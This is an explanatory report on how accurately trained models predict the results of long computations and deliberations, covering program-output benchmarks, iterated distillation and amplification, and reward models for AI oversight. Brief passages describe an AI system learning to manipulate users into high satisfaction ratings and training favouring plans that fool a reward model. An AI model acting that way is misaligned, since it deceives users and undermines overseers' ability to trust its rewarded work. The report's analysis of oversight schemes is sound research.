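# How reliably learned models predict the outcomes of long deliberations

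## What does it mean to predict the outcome of a long deliberation?

Predicting the outcome of a long deliberation means giving the answer that a slow process would reach, without running the whole process. The slow process may be a program that runs for thousands of steps, a search through the possible moves in a game, a language model reasoning at length, or a person researching a question for a week. A trained model that predicts the answer well can save most of the time and cost of running the process. Researchers test how accurate these predictions are and how their accuracy changes as the process gets longer.

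*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which language models had to state the number that a short Python program would print. The models received only the program's text and its input, and could not run code. The program reads a string of zeros and ones from left to right, keeping two counts and a running total. At each character it updates both counts by a fixed rule and adds the second count to the total. When the input is "01" repeated 501 times, the loop runs 1,002 times and the program prints 251502. A computer gets this number by carrying out every update.

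A model can also be asked to predict what a person will conclude after long deliberation. Suppose a fact-checker spends a week reading documents and phoning experts before giving a verdict on a politician's claim. The model could receive the claim on Monday and have to predict Friday's verdict immediately. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) lists other cases, including a jury's verdict, a doctor's advice after a thorough examination, and a researcher's rating of a paper after a careful reading.

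Some proposals for supervising AI systems depend on such predictions. In iterated distillation and amplification, a fast model learns to give in a single call the answers that a slower process reaches through many calls (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, 2019).

### Targets, predictors and traces

The slow process is the target process, and the model that estimates its answer with less work is the predictor. A prediction is right if it matches the answer the target process would give, whether or not that answer is true. If a program has a bug and prints 12 where its author wanted 13, the right prediction is 12. A predictor of the fact-checker's verdict likewise has to reproduce the fact-checker's mistakes.

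An execution trace is the record of each step that a program takes and of the values of its variables after that step. In the program above, a 0 sets the first count to 1 and the second to the sum of the two old counts. A 1 sets the first count to the old second count, and the second to the old first count plus 1. Both counts start at zero, so the trace begins like this:

| Step | Character | First count | Second count | Total |
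|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 12 |

Trace length is the number of steps in the trace, which is 1,002 here if each run through the loop counts as one step. Chen and colleagues instead count the low-level instructions that the Python interpreter executes, and each run through the loop takes several of these. They use a different count for C++ programs, so their trace lengths for the two languages are not comparable.

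A predictor can arrive at 251502 in more than one way. In direct prediction, it gives the number at once, with no written intermediate steps. In written reasoning, also called chain of thought, it produces text before its answer and can use that text to work through all 1,002 lines of the trace. It can also exploit a regularity that makes most of the steps unnecessary. In the table, successive "01" pairs add 2, 4, 6 and so on, so the total after each pair is 2, then 6, then 12. After *m* pairs the total is *m*(*m* + 1), so a predictor that notices the pattern can find the total for all 501 pairs with a single multiplication, 501 × 502 = 251502.

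These ways overlap, since a model can use a regularity silently or work it out in writing, and we can't tell from a correct final answer which it did. They also show that trace length is a limited measure, because it measures the length of the target process, and a long process can have a very short summary. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) gives the example of parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A program that reads from left to right needs 1,024 steps for 1,024 digits, but combining the digits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes only ten rounds.

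Letting a model write before it answers greatly affects its accuracy. On the longer inputs in the tests by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro predicted the final output correctly in 71% of cases with its reasoning mode on and 14.5% with it off.

### Why a single pass does a fixed amount of sequential work

Part of the explanation is how language models work. A language model is a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The network takes in a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to each sum. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples and gradually adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones.

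Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an essay on looped transformers, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) describes how a transformer processes text. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which works on each token separately. The model then outputs a probability for each possible next token. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. To produce a longer text, the model adds one token and makes another pass.

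A model processes thousands of tokens in parallel within each block, but it runs the blocks one after another, and their number is fixed by the model's design. For Google's Gemma 3 models, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives an upper bound on the longest chain of elementary operations in a forward pass in which each operation has to wait for the one before. These are operations such as single additions and multiplications. In the largest model, the chain has at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* of them, where *T* is the number of tokens. Doubling the length of the text raises this bound by only 20, and at the maximum length it is 11,662. Each block uses many of these operations, so the bound does not mean that the model could follow a loop for 11,662 rounds.

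Some programs take a single input, the number of times to run a loop. Changing that input from 1,000 to 1,000,000 makes the target process a thousand times longer but the text only three digits longer. A model that predicts the result directly still has only one forward pass, or a few if the answer takes several tokens, and each pass is practically as deep as before. Written reasoning loosens this limit because each new token adds a pass that can use everything written so far. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that written steps let shallow transformers perform serial computations that they otherwise could not.

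Some recent models add depth to a pass by sending each token through the same blocks several times. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a model that runs its middle layers three times for every token. The company also built a research version with an adjustable number of loops. Its "time horizon" without written reasoning, a measure of how long a task it can manage, rose from 16 seconds with one loop to 37 seconds with three. Three loops per token is still a fixed amount of work, however long the target process is. Raschka also describes designs in which the number of loops varies from token to token, up to a set maximum. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two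 of GPT-4, a model from 2023.

### What "reliable" can mean

A predictor's reliability depends on the cases used to test it. Researchers most often report average accuracy on familiar cases, meaning the share of right answers on new cases from the same source as the training examples. Accuracy on unfamiliar cases is usually lower. Evans and colleagues (2019) cite a set of school mathematics questions on which the best model answered 76% correctly when the quantities were within the range of the training examples and 50% when they were outside it.

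Worst-case accuracy is accuracy on the hardest kind of case, including cases picked to make the predictor fail. Random testing reveals little about it. If a predictor gets all 1,000 random cases right, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), and all the failures could be on one kind of case.

A predictor can have high average accuracy and still fail on long computations. Suppose that, out of 10,000 programs, 9,900 contain a loop that runs fewer than 100 times and 100 contain a loop that runs more than 1,000 times. A predictor that gives the right output for every program with a short loop and the wrong output for every program with a long one has an average accuracy of 99%, but its accuracy on long loops is zero.

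*What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this in a real product. Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, chooses from a list of options in a single forward pass, which takes about 0.2 seconds. The paper divided 738 practical decision questions into 646 that a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered correctly in one forward pass and 92 that it got wrong that way. Jev answered 97.5% of the first group correctly and 74% of the second, or 94.6% overall. With equal numbers of both kinds, the same rates would average about 86%.

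The researchers also ranked the questions by how much Qwen3.8-27B had to write to solve them. Jev's accuracy fell from 99% on questions that took fewer than 250 tokens of reasoning to 50% on those that took more than 4,000. There were few hard questions, and nearly all of Jev's shortfall against a model that reasons in writing comes from one set of test questions about policies, dates and rules with several steps. The direction of the effect is still clear, and 23 versions of similar open models had the same weakness.

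A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A calibrated model can be useful even if it is often wrong, because a system can accept its confident answers and run the slow process for the rest, as Evans and colleagues propose. However, calibration over a whole set of cases has the same weakness as average accuracy. If the predictor in the invented example attached 99% confidence to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated over the 10,000 programs, but nobody could tell from its confidence that its answers about the long loops were less reliable.

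Confidence can also be a poor guide to mistakes that come from outside the model. Yang and colleagues gave Jev logs in which a user joined and left various projects, and asked which projects the user belonged to at the end. Jev's confidence was a fair guide to its mistakes. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 83% of the time. The researchers then added a summary of the log that omitted the latest change. Jev often gave the outdated answer from the summary, although the log contradicted it, and the figure dropped to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

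### Programs as a test case

Programs are well suited to measuring this because running one determines the right answer without a human judge. A computer can also count the steps and generate new programs and inputs without limit. Experimenters can lengthen the computation while keeping the program the same. Chen and colleagues did this by pairing each program with a shorter-running and a longer-running input. They measured every pair three times to confirm that the second input produced the longer trace, and removed two programs whose output varied between runs.

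If accuracy falls on longer runs, the extra steps may not be the only cause, because longer runs often also involve larger numbers, a longer answer or different branches of the program. Models may also have seen publicly available programs during training, and Chen and colleagues could not measure how much this helped.

The comparison with human deliberation is looser. Many slow judgments, such as a reader's decision about how useful a book was, have no exact right answer. People are also inconsistent. If a person would answer yes to a question nine times out of ten, and no the other time for no discernible reason, even the best possible predictor will be wrong one time in ten. A program with a fixed input and no random element always gives the same output, so it doesn't limit a predictor's accuracy in this way.

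People also don't follow a fixed procedure, whereas a program's text specifies every step and, together with the input, contains all the information needed to work out the answer. The fact-checker may change methods partway through or find a document that the question didn't mention, so predicting the verdict then requires knowledge of the world as well as computation. Records of human deliberation are also poor. Evans and colleagues point out in their 2018 report that people who review academic papers don't disclose whether they spent ten minutes or two hours, so there is often no human equivalent of trace length to measure. The data are also expensive to collect. If finding the errors in one recorded lecture takes five hours of checking, nobody can afford millions of such judgments.

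Human judgments may in one respect be easier to predict than the results of long calculations. Someone halfway through a long calculation may have no idea what the result will be. But on many everyday questions, a person's first guess is already somewhat accurate and improves with further thought, so a predictor has useful information before the deliberation ends.

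## Why do some oversight schemes depend on such predictions?

An oversight scheme is a way for people to supervise an AI system, including how they decide what its training should reward. Training needs a signal, either a right answer to copy or a score to increase. For some tasks a computer can supply this signal, for example by checking who won a game of Go, and for others a person can, by labelling a photograph or steering a robot. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) deals with tasks too large for any one person to perform or judge, such as setting economic policy, protecting a big computer network or designing a city's transit system.

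The ways to train a system on such tasks without long deliberation all have drawbacks. People could wait to see how a transit system turns out, but each piece of evidence would take about ten years to arrive. They could ask an expert for a snap judgment, which may be poor. They could use something easy to measure, such as users' satisfaction ratings, but a system trained hard on these ratings may learn to manipulate users into giving high ones. Or they could train the system on similar tasks that people can check, and hope that it does equally well on the others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that this assumes good results on the checkable tasks indicate good results on the others, both in training and after deployment, and that good results in training carry over to deployment.

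A better target may be the conclusion a person would reach after long thought with plenty of help. A transit planner with a month and a team of AI assistants could estimate costs, forecast demand and look for risks before choosing between two designs. The choice might still be wrong, but it would probably be better than a snap judgment. The overseer is the person, with or without AI assistants, whose considered answers serve as the training target.

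Verdicts from long deliberations take too long to collect for every training example. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a network needed tens of millions of correct answers as training data to learn small puzzles about graphs and permutations. A model would therefore have to predict nearly all verdicts. Christiano's scheme, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), builds such a predictor in stages.

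### How the training works

IDA starts from a series of tasks of increasing difficulty. In the 2019 description by Evans and colleagues, the easiest tasks form level 0, and a person can split any task at a higher level into a few slightly easier tasks from the level below. One of their examples is multiplication. Level 0 contains products of single digits and multiplication by 10. A harder product such as 8 × 17 splits into 8 × 10 and 8 × 7, and adding 80 and 56 gives 136. Training then goes through these steps:

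1. Base cases: the model learns to reproduce correct answers to the level 0 tasks.
2. Decomposition: the model learns from human demonstrations how to split a harder task and how to combine the answers to its parts.
3. Amplification: the model splits each level 1 task, answers the parts directly and combines the results. This takes several calls to the model.
4. Distillation: the model trains on the answers from the amplification step until it can give them in a single call, without splitting the task.
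5. Repetition: the model splits level 2 tasks into level 1 tasks, which it can now answer directly, and the cycle continues upwards.

Amplification makes the model more capable but slower, and distillation makes it fast again. Without distillation, if every task splits into two, a task at level 20 requires more than a million answers at level 0. With distillation, it requires only two direct answers from level 19 and a step to combine them, so nobody has to build the whole tree of subquestions, even during training.

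Christiano and colleagues train two models. X answers questions, and H′ imitates a human expert, H. H takes a question, asks X a fixed number of subquestions one at a time, and combines the answers into a final answer. H′ learns from transcripts of these exchanges to predict each subquestion and the final answer that H would give. H′ then takes H's place and, with X's help, answers a much larger number of questions. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers. All these processes run at the same time.

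The separate model H′ saves human effort because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve whole tasks. It has to keep learning throughout training, because X's answers change and H reacts to them. At first X answers at random, so its replies are useless to H, and H can only answer questions that need no help. X learns to copy these simple answers. H can then use X's answers to work out slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too.

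H also doesn't need to read everything relevant to a question. If asked about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, H can read small parts of it and ask X, which processes the whole text, about other parts.

### What the distilled model has to predict

In each round, X predicts the result of one layer of decomposition. H′ splits the question, the current version of X answers the subquestions directly, and H′ combines the answers. In the 2018 experiments this took between three and ten calls to each model. X never trains on the output of a full tree that reaches the base cases.

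Permutation powering, one of the experimental tasks, shows the difference. A permutation σ of 64 items maps each item to one of the 64, with no two items mapped to the same one. σ¹³(x) is the item reached by starting at x and applying σ 13 times. To find it, the decomposer first queries X for σ⁶(x). If X returns y, the decomposer queries X for σ⁶(y). If X returns z, the decomposer looks up σ(z), which is the final answer. Lookups of a single application are always correct. The same method works for any power, because an even power is half that power applied twice, and an odd power needs one more lookup.

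| Power | One layer of decomposition | Lookups if fully expanded |
|---|---|---|
| σ³ | three lookups | 3 |
| σ⁶ | σ³ twice | 6 |
| σ¹³ | σ⁶ twice, then one lookup | 13 |

Expanding σ¹³(x) fully takes 13 lookups in sequence. Decomposing it only once takes two answers from X and one lookup. After distillation, X gives the answer in one call. The experiment used powers up to 63, which takes five levels: 2 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 15, 16 to 31, and 32 to 63.

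X can predict its target perfectly and still be wrong about σ¹³(x). If X has learned a wrong answer for σ⁶(x), the amplified answer for σ¹³(x) will usually be wrong too, and X will learn to reproduce it. The overseer would want X to agree with the fully expanded tree, and matching the amplified answer in one round does not guarantee that.

X also doesn't have to follow the decomposition, since its training data contain only questions and final answers. A network could, for instance, combine the whole permutation with itself to get σ², combine σ² with itself to get σ⁴, and reach σ³² in five rounds, each handling all 64 items in parallel. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. It also means that we can't infer from the decomposition how the trained model gets its answers.

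### The 2018 experiment

In each of the experiment's five tasks, X received a set of facts, such as the list of connections in a graph, and answered questions about them. A hand-coded algorithm supplied the decompositions in place of the human.

| Task | Typical question | Queries to the decomposer |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Which item is reached from x after k applications of σ? | 7,000 |
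| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given a list of definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern? | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the connected group of points that contains x? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from s to t in a directed graph? | 24,000 |

Sequential assignments is the task closest to predicting a program's output. Its list of definitions is a short program without loops, in which each variable is either a number from 1 to 8 or the result of applying f to two earlier variables. To find the last value, the decomposer looks up the variable's definition, asks X for the values of the two earlier variables in it, and looks up the value of f for that pair.

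Problem sizes ranged from 8 to 64, meaning up to 64 definitions for this task. Training began at size 8, and the size increased each time X matched at least 85% of the answers in its training set. Those answers came from the amplified system, so the threshold measured agreement with that system rather than correctness. The decomposer could return a question mark when the subanswers contradicted each other. The researchers excluded these cases from the 85% because they are easy to predict without mastering the task.

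X performed almost as well as the same kind of network trained on correct answers, and at worst it learned modestly more slowly. It needed much less from an outside expert, who provided 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions, whereas the other network needed tens of millions of correct answers. X still trained on a very large number of answers, but the system generated them itself, which roughly doubled the computation per question. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more decompositions than these did.

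The researchers also tracked accuracy on permutation powering at each level during training. X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, because it needed several correct answers from that level to get one right. So at any point in training, X did worse on higher powers than on lower ones. X's accuracy on the largest problems also dropped each time the problem size increased, which gave its learning curve a sawtooth shape.

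This is good evidence that a network can keep up with its own amplified answers through a few levels of difficulty. It is weaker evidence about long deliberations, because the longest chain in permutation powering has 63 lookups, and repeated squaring gets the same answer in far fewer parallel steps.

Christiano and colleagues list four simplifications of their own:

- An algorithm could split every question, so the results don't show whether people can split interesting real questions, or whether a model could learn the messier decompositions that people would produce.
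- A computer could work out the correct answers. This made the experiments cheap to run and easy to score, but IDA is meant for tasks where neither a computer nor a person can supply the answers.
- X learned by copying answers. In many important applications, the researchers expect to learn a score from the amplified system and train X to raise it.
- The training questions already covered all the subquestions that would come up. In a realistic case, the designer would have to build a set of questions with this property.

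The scheme also assumes that a person with several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, their answers are still worth learning from. The copies can work one after another and have no conflicting interests, so Christiano and colleagues think coordinating them should be easier than running a human organization.

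Evans and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people can split every hard task into slightly easier ones. A problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook is a difficult case, because readers would normally solve it with concepts they have built up over weeks of easier exercises. It isn't clear how to pass that understanding to assistants who each see only one small question.

### Limits of distillation, and a proposed test on programs

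Even if people can split every task, the distillation step may fail. Evans and colleagues point out that a small, simple network can't learn to multiply large integers in one call, even when it trains on correct answers. IDA would generally make the learning harder, because the network would train on its own answers, some of them wrong.

They also warn that, for any model, it is not generally possible to distill an exponentially large tree of calls into a single call, because a forward pass does a fixed amount of work. If each question splits into two, adding a level doubles the number of base questions in the tree but adds nothing to the work that one call can do. Training in small rounds makes the training data feasible to produce, but it doesn't remove this limit. Each round adds only one layer, yet by the twentieth round X has to give in one call the answer that a tree with a million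 base questions would give.

Distillation can therefore succeed only where a shorter computation gives the tree's answer or a useful approximation of it. The game-playing program AlphaZero is an encouraging example, since its network learns enough from a huge game-tree search to play very well, though not perfectly.

To find out how often this works, Evans and colleagues proposed applying IDA to running computer programs. A program breaks a task into procedures, which call other procedures, down to the basic operations of the programming language. Research on neural program interpretation had already trained networks to imitate these internal steps as well as the final output. In the IDA version, the procedure calls would serve as the decompositions, and the model would learn to skip them.

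Sorting is a simple example. One standard program sorts eight numbers by sorting each half and then merging them. A model that can sort four numbers in one call could follow this program to sort eight, using one call for each half. It would then train on the results until it could sort eight numbers in one call, and go on to sixteen.

Evans and colleagues expected distillation to be hard. A network that stands in for a complicated algorithm will probably make some errors, and these will usually be larger on inputs unlike its training data. The errors would cause trouble during training, when later rounds build on them, and again when people use the finished model. The project aimed in part to measure how well distillation works for different kinds of programs and different orders of training.

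The proposal left several choices open. Evans and colleagues thought that programs made of pure functions, whose results depend only on their inputs, would suit IDA better than programs that change stored variables. They also questioned whether to aim for perfect accuracy on a narrow task. They suggested that it might matter more for a model to be right most of the time on much larger inputs, or for one network to learn many algorithms. As of June 2019 they were not working on the project but were interested in collaborating. When they wrote, the 2018 experiment was the only published implementation of IDA.

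### Later trials on language models

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (Zhang and Parkes, 2023) describes the most similar later experiment, which was on addition. Zhang and Parkes started with ByT5, a language model with 582 million weights that reads and writes text one character at a time. They used a script to generate correct examples with numbers of up to six digits, which taught the model both to give the sum directly and to write out a single step that shortens the problem. For 141 + 123, the model writes that 1 + 3 = 4, so the sum ends in 4, and that 14 + 12 remains.

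For numbers with seven or more digits, the model had to produce its own training answers. It shortened each problem by one digit and guessed the rest directly, then shortened it by another digit and guessed again, until it had five guesses. The most common guess became the answer. The model also solved the problem with the two numbers swapped, and the system discarded the problem if the two answers differed. The model then trained to give the remaining answers directly, and moved on to numbers with one more digit.

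This continued for 22 rounds. The final model's direct answers were 98 to 100% correct at every length up to 29 digits, although it had seen no outside examples with more than six. Beyond that, its accuracy fell steeply:

| Digits | Up to 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct direct answers | 98–100% | 88% | 79% | 52% | 26% | 2% | 0% |

Repeated distillation can thus train a language model to solve problems well beyond its original examples, at least in addition. But the model was reliable only up to about the length it had practised, and it failed completely a few digits beyond that. Zhang and Parkes think the process ended because errors accumulated. Addition is also a mild test of the limit on a single pass, because longer sums have longer answers and so get more passes, about 30 for a 30-digit sum. In permutation powering, a higher power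 doesn't lengthen the answer, so it gets no more passes.

Some of the improvement in experiments like this could come from repeated practice rather than decomposition. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a small transformer to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written backwards so that the carrying starts with the first digit. They then had it answer 17-digit problems directly, trained it on its own answers, and added another digit in each round. The model reached nearly perfect accuracy at 100 digits without splitting any problem into smaller ones. This works because a network that has mastered one length can often manage the next.

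The same method failed on multiplication and finding paths through mazes, where errors accumulated unless the researchers filtered the answers by length or took a majority vote. Decomposition clearly helped in the experiment by Zhang and Parkes. Their model's error rate was extremely high when it directly answered problems one digit longer than those it had practised, and shortening the problems first greatly reduced it.

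Other recent methods improve a language model over several rounds but use an outside check on its answers. In *LADDER* (2025), a model writes easier versions of a hard problem, then easier versions of those, until it reaches some it can solve. It practises on these while a computer checks its answers numerically. With this training, a model scored 73% on the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a contest in solving integrals, and 90% when it also practised on variants of each test problem. The model uses the easier problems only for practice, whereas in IDA it would combine their answers into an answer to the original problem.

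*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes a simpler loop, in which a model with 4 billion weights attempts planning problems and trains on the attempts that succeed. Its performance more than doubled within five generations. The training data include the model's written reasoning, so the experiment does not test direct prediction. Both methods also need a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the tasks IDA is meant for don't have one.

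The company Deep Cogito has used the name IDA for its method of training much larger models. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced models with 3 to 70 billion weights. In the company's version, amplification means giving the model more computation, for example by letting it reason in writing, check its answers or make several attempts. No person shows the model how to split questions. The company then trains the model to reach the improved answers with less computation.

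Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the method to a model with 671 billion weights. The stated aim was for the model to guess the result of its own reasoning without carrying it out, which is very close to direct prediction. The largest model matched a version of DeepSeek R1 with reasoning on, while writing 60% less, and a version of DeepSeek v3 with reasoning off. This suggests that the training moved some of the work from written reasoning into the weights. But the comparisons are with other companies' models, so they don't show how often Cogito's quick answers agree with its own slow ones, or whether agreement falls as the reasoning gets longer.

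*SAGE-32B* (2026) calls part of its training "Distillation and Amplification", but the method is quite different from IDA. The model learns from examples produced by a larger, stronger model, DeepSeek, whereas in IDA it would learn from an amplified version of itself.

### Predicting an overseer's verdict

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists IDA among proposals for supervising tasks that people can't easily judge. Another is recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarizes it, models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and each generation helps train a more capable one.

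A reward model scores a piece of work, such as a transit plan. In the simplest case, the score predicts how a person would rate the plan after a quick look. If people want training to reflect more careful judgment, they can have overseers study a limited number of plans for a week each, with AI assistants, and train the reward model on those verdicts. The reward model then scores millions of other plans immediately. Each score directly predicts what the overseer would conclude after a week, just as X's answer in IDA directly predicts the answer the amplified system would give.

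A reward model only has to predict a plan's rating, which may be easier than producing the plan. But training favours plans that score well, and a plan can score well either because the overseer would approve of it or because the reward model overestimates its rating. Training will tend to find plans of both kinds, so a reward model that is accurate on ordinary plans can be much less accurate on the plans that training favours.

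## How accurately do models predict what a program will output?

The best language models predict the output of very short programs almost perfectly. On longer runs of competition programs, the best model in a 2026 test was right about three times in four when it reasoned first, and one time in three at its minimum reasoning setting. Many models do much worse when researchers change a program's input or the meaning of its symbols, so some of their success probably comes from familiarity with common code.

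### Early tests

Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained neural networks to read short Python programs one character at a time and predict the number each would print. They used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in order and has a fixed amount of memory. The networks had to learn even that "+" means addition. The programs could contain arithmetic, variables, choices between two values, and loops, but not nested loops. One program starts with 8584, adds 920 eight times, and then adds 1500 and 7567, so it prints 25011.

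Zaremba and Sutskever measured a program's difficulty by its length, meaning the number of digits in its numbers, and its nesting, meaning how many times it combined one operation with another. Neither is the same as trace length. With four-digit numbers, a loop could run at most 16 times.

The order of training mattered a great deal. Training only on programs of the target difficulty gave poor results, and starting with easy programs and gradually making them harder was sometimes worse. Zaremba and Sutskever suggest that a network trained only on easy programs spreads a few digits across its whole memory, then has to reorganize that memory when the numbers get longer. The best method for programs combined the gradual increase in difficulty with a random mix of all difficulties, and a network trained this way learned to add two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy.

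Such figures overstate the networks' accuracy, because they count single characters rather than whole answers. When a network predicted a digit, it also received the correct earlier digits, even if it had got them wrong. One test program starts with 1079 and adds 4729 ten times. The right output is 48369, and the network with the best training predicted 48009, which is wrong but has three of the five digits right.

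Zaremba and Sutskever did not know how much their networks relied on memorization. A network that adds each column of digits but never carries would still get some sums completely right. The test programs came from the same source as the training programs, so the results couldn't rule out shortcuts like this.

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tested general-purpose language models on 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Code Llama 34B, a language model, wrote about 102,000 candidate functions with sample inputs, and the researchers ran them to get the correct outputs. They removed functions that involved difficult arithmetic or took more than two seconds to run, because they wanted problems that a good programmer could solve in about a minute without taking notes. They then picked 800 of the remaining functions at random.

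One function removes every "a" from the end of a piece of text, and then every "e" from the end of what remains. GPT-4 predicted "xxxx" for the input "xxxxaaee". The right answer is "xxxxaa", because the text ends in "e" and so the first step removes nothing.

On CRUXEval, GPT-4 got 63% of the outputs right when it answered directly and 81% when it reasoned in writing first. The best open model got 44% right when answering directly. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) reports 99.1% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. CRUXEval can therefore no longer separate the best models, and its functions are too short to reveal much about long computations. Most later tests of this kind also use single functions or short extracts, according to a comparison in *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026).

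### The same program on a shorter and a longer input

The benchmark by Chen and colleagues, published in October 2026, is the most useful evidence on longer runs. It has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, make up 318 cases, and 22 come from another contest collection. Another 30 are textbook algorithms, such as those for sorting or searching text. The last 30 run one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs, on different inputs.

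Each case has four questions. Two are about the program's final output, one for a shorter-running input and the other for a longer-running one. The remaining two are about the values of several variables on the longer input, one partway through a loop and the other just after the loop ends. For these two questions, the researchers add a few lines that stop the program at the chosen point and print the values.

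In one case, the program prints 251502 when its input is "01" repeated 501 times. It solves a contest problem about NAND, an operation that takes two binary digits and gives 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. The problem is to combine the digits of each unbroken stretch of the input from left to right with NAND, and count how many stretches give 1.

To avoid working through each stretch separately, the program keeps two counts. The first is the number of stretches ending at the current character that give 0, and the second is the number that give 1. If the next character is 0, all these stretches give 1 when extended, because NAND with 0 always gives 1, and the new stretch containing only that 0 gives 0. If the next character is 1, every result flips, and the new one-character stretch adds one to the second count. The running total adds up the second counts. For the short input 00110, they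 are 0, 1, 2, 2 and 4, so the program prints 9.

| Question | Input | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the short run | 00110 | 9 |
| Output of the long run | "01" 501 times | 251502 |
| Values inside the loop | "01" 501 times, stopped after 501 characters | Total 63250, second count 500 |
| Values after the loop | "01" 501 times, stopped after all 1,002 characters | Total 251502, second count 2 |

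The pattern that gives 251502 also helps with the question about the middle of the run. The first 501 characters are 250 complete pairs and one extra 0. The pairs bring the total to 250 × 251 = 62,750, and the extra 0 adds 500. But a model using this shortcut has to account for the run stopping halfway through a pair. It also has to report more than one value, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong.

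Chen and colleagues tested four models without tools. They ran three of them both with long reasoning and with reasoning off. For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" was the provider's "minimal" setting, so this model may still have reasoned a little. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among the responses the researchers received.

| Model and reasoning setting | Short run, output | Long run, output | Inside the loop | After the loop |
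|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With reasoning on, every model did worse on long runs than on short ones, and worse still on the variable values. The models' scores were also much further apart on long runs. Qwen3.8-27B was 11 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on short runs and 33 points behind on long ones, so a test with only short runs would have hidden most of the difference.

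The results with reasoning off are the most relevant to distillation, and accuracy there is low even for short runs. However, these were general-purpose models, and a network trained specifically to predict program outputs might do better.

Without reasoning, the models also did far worse on variable values than on final outputs. Qwen3.8-27B got about one final output in eight right but none of the 800 questions about variables. A likely reason is that some final outputs, such as a "yes" or "no" answer to a contest problem, are much easier to guess than a set of exact values from the middle of a run.

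In 2,397 matched pairs for the Python programs, the same model, with the same reasoning setting, answered questions about a program's run on a shorter and a longer input. The model was right only on the shorter input in 528 pairs and right only on the longer input in 147. Accuracy was 15.9 percentage points lower on the longer inputs (95% interval 12.1 to 20.1).

With reasoning on, 339 answers went from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right. With reasoning off, the numbers were much closer, at 189 and 121. This again suggests that many of the answers given without reasoning were guesses that happened to be right for one input and not the other. The researchers collected only one answer to each question, so they could not measure how many answers would change on a second attempt.

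The models almost completely failed on the NetworkX routine, which finds a minimum-cost flow through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got 6 of 120 questions right, all of them about final outputs, and no other setting produced a correct answer. One routine can't represent library code in general, but the result shows that some ordinary, useful programs are still far beyond what these models can predict.

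The test did not include models from Anthropic or Google, and no results from newer models appear to be public as of early December 2026. The 77% on long runs is therefore the best measured result, but current models may do better.

### Is the length of the run to blame?

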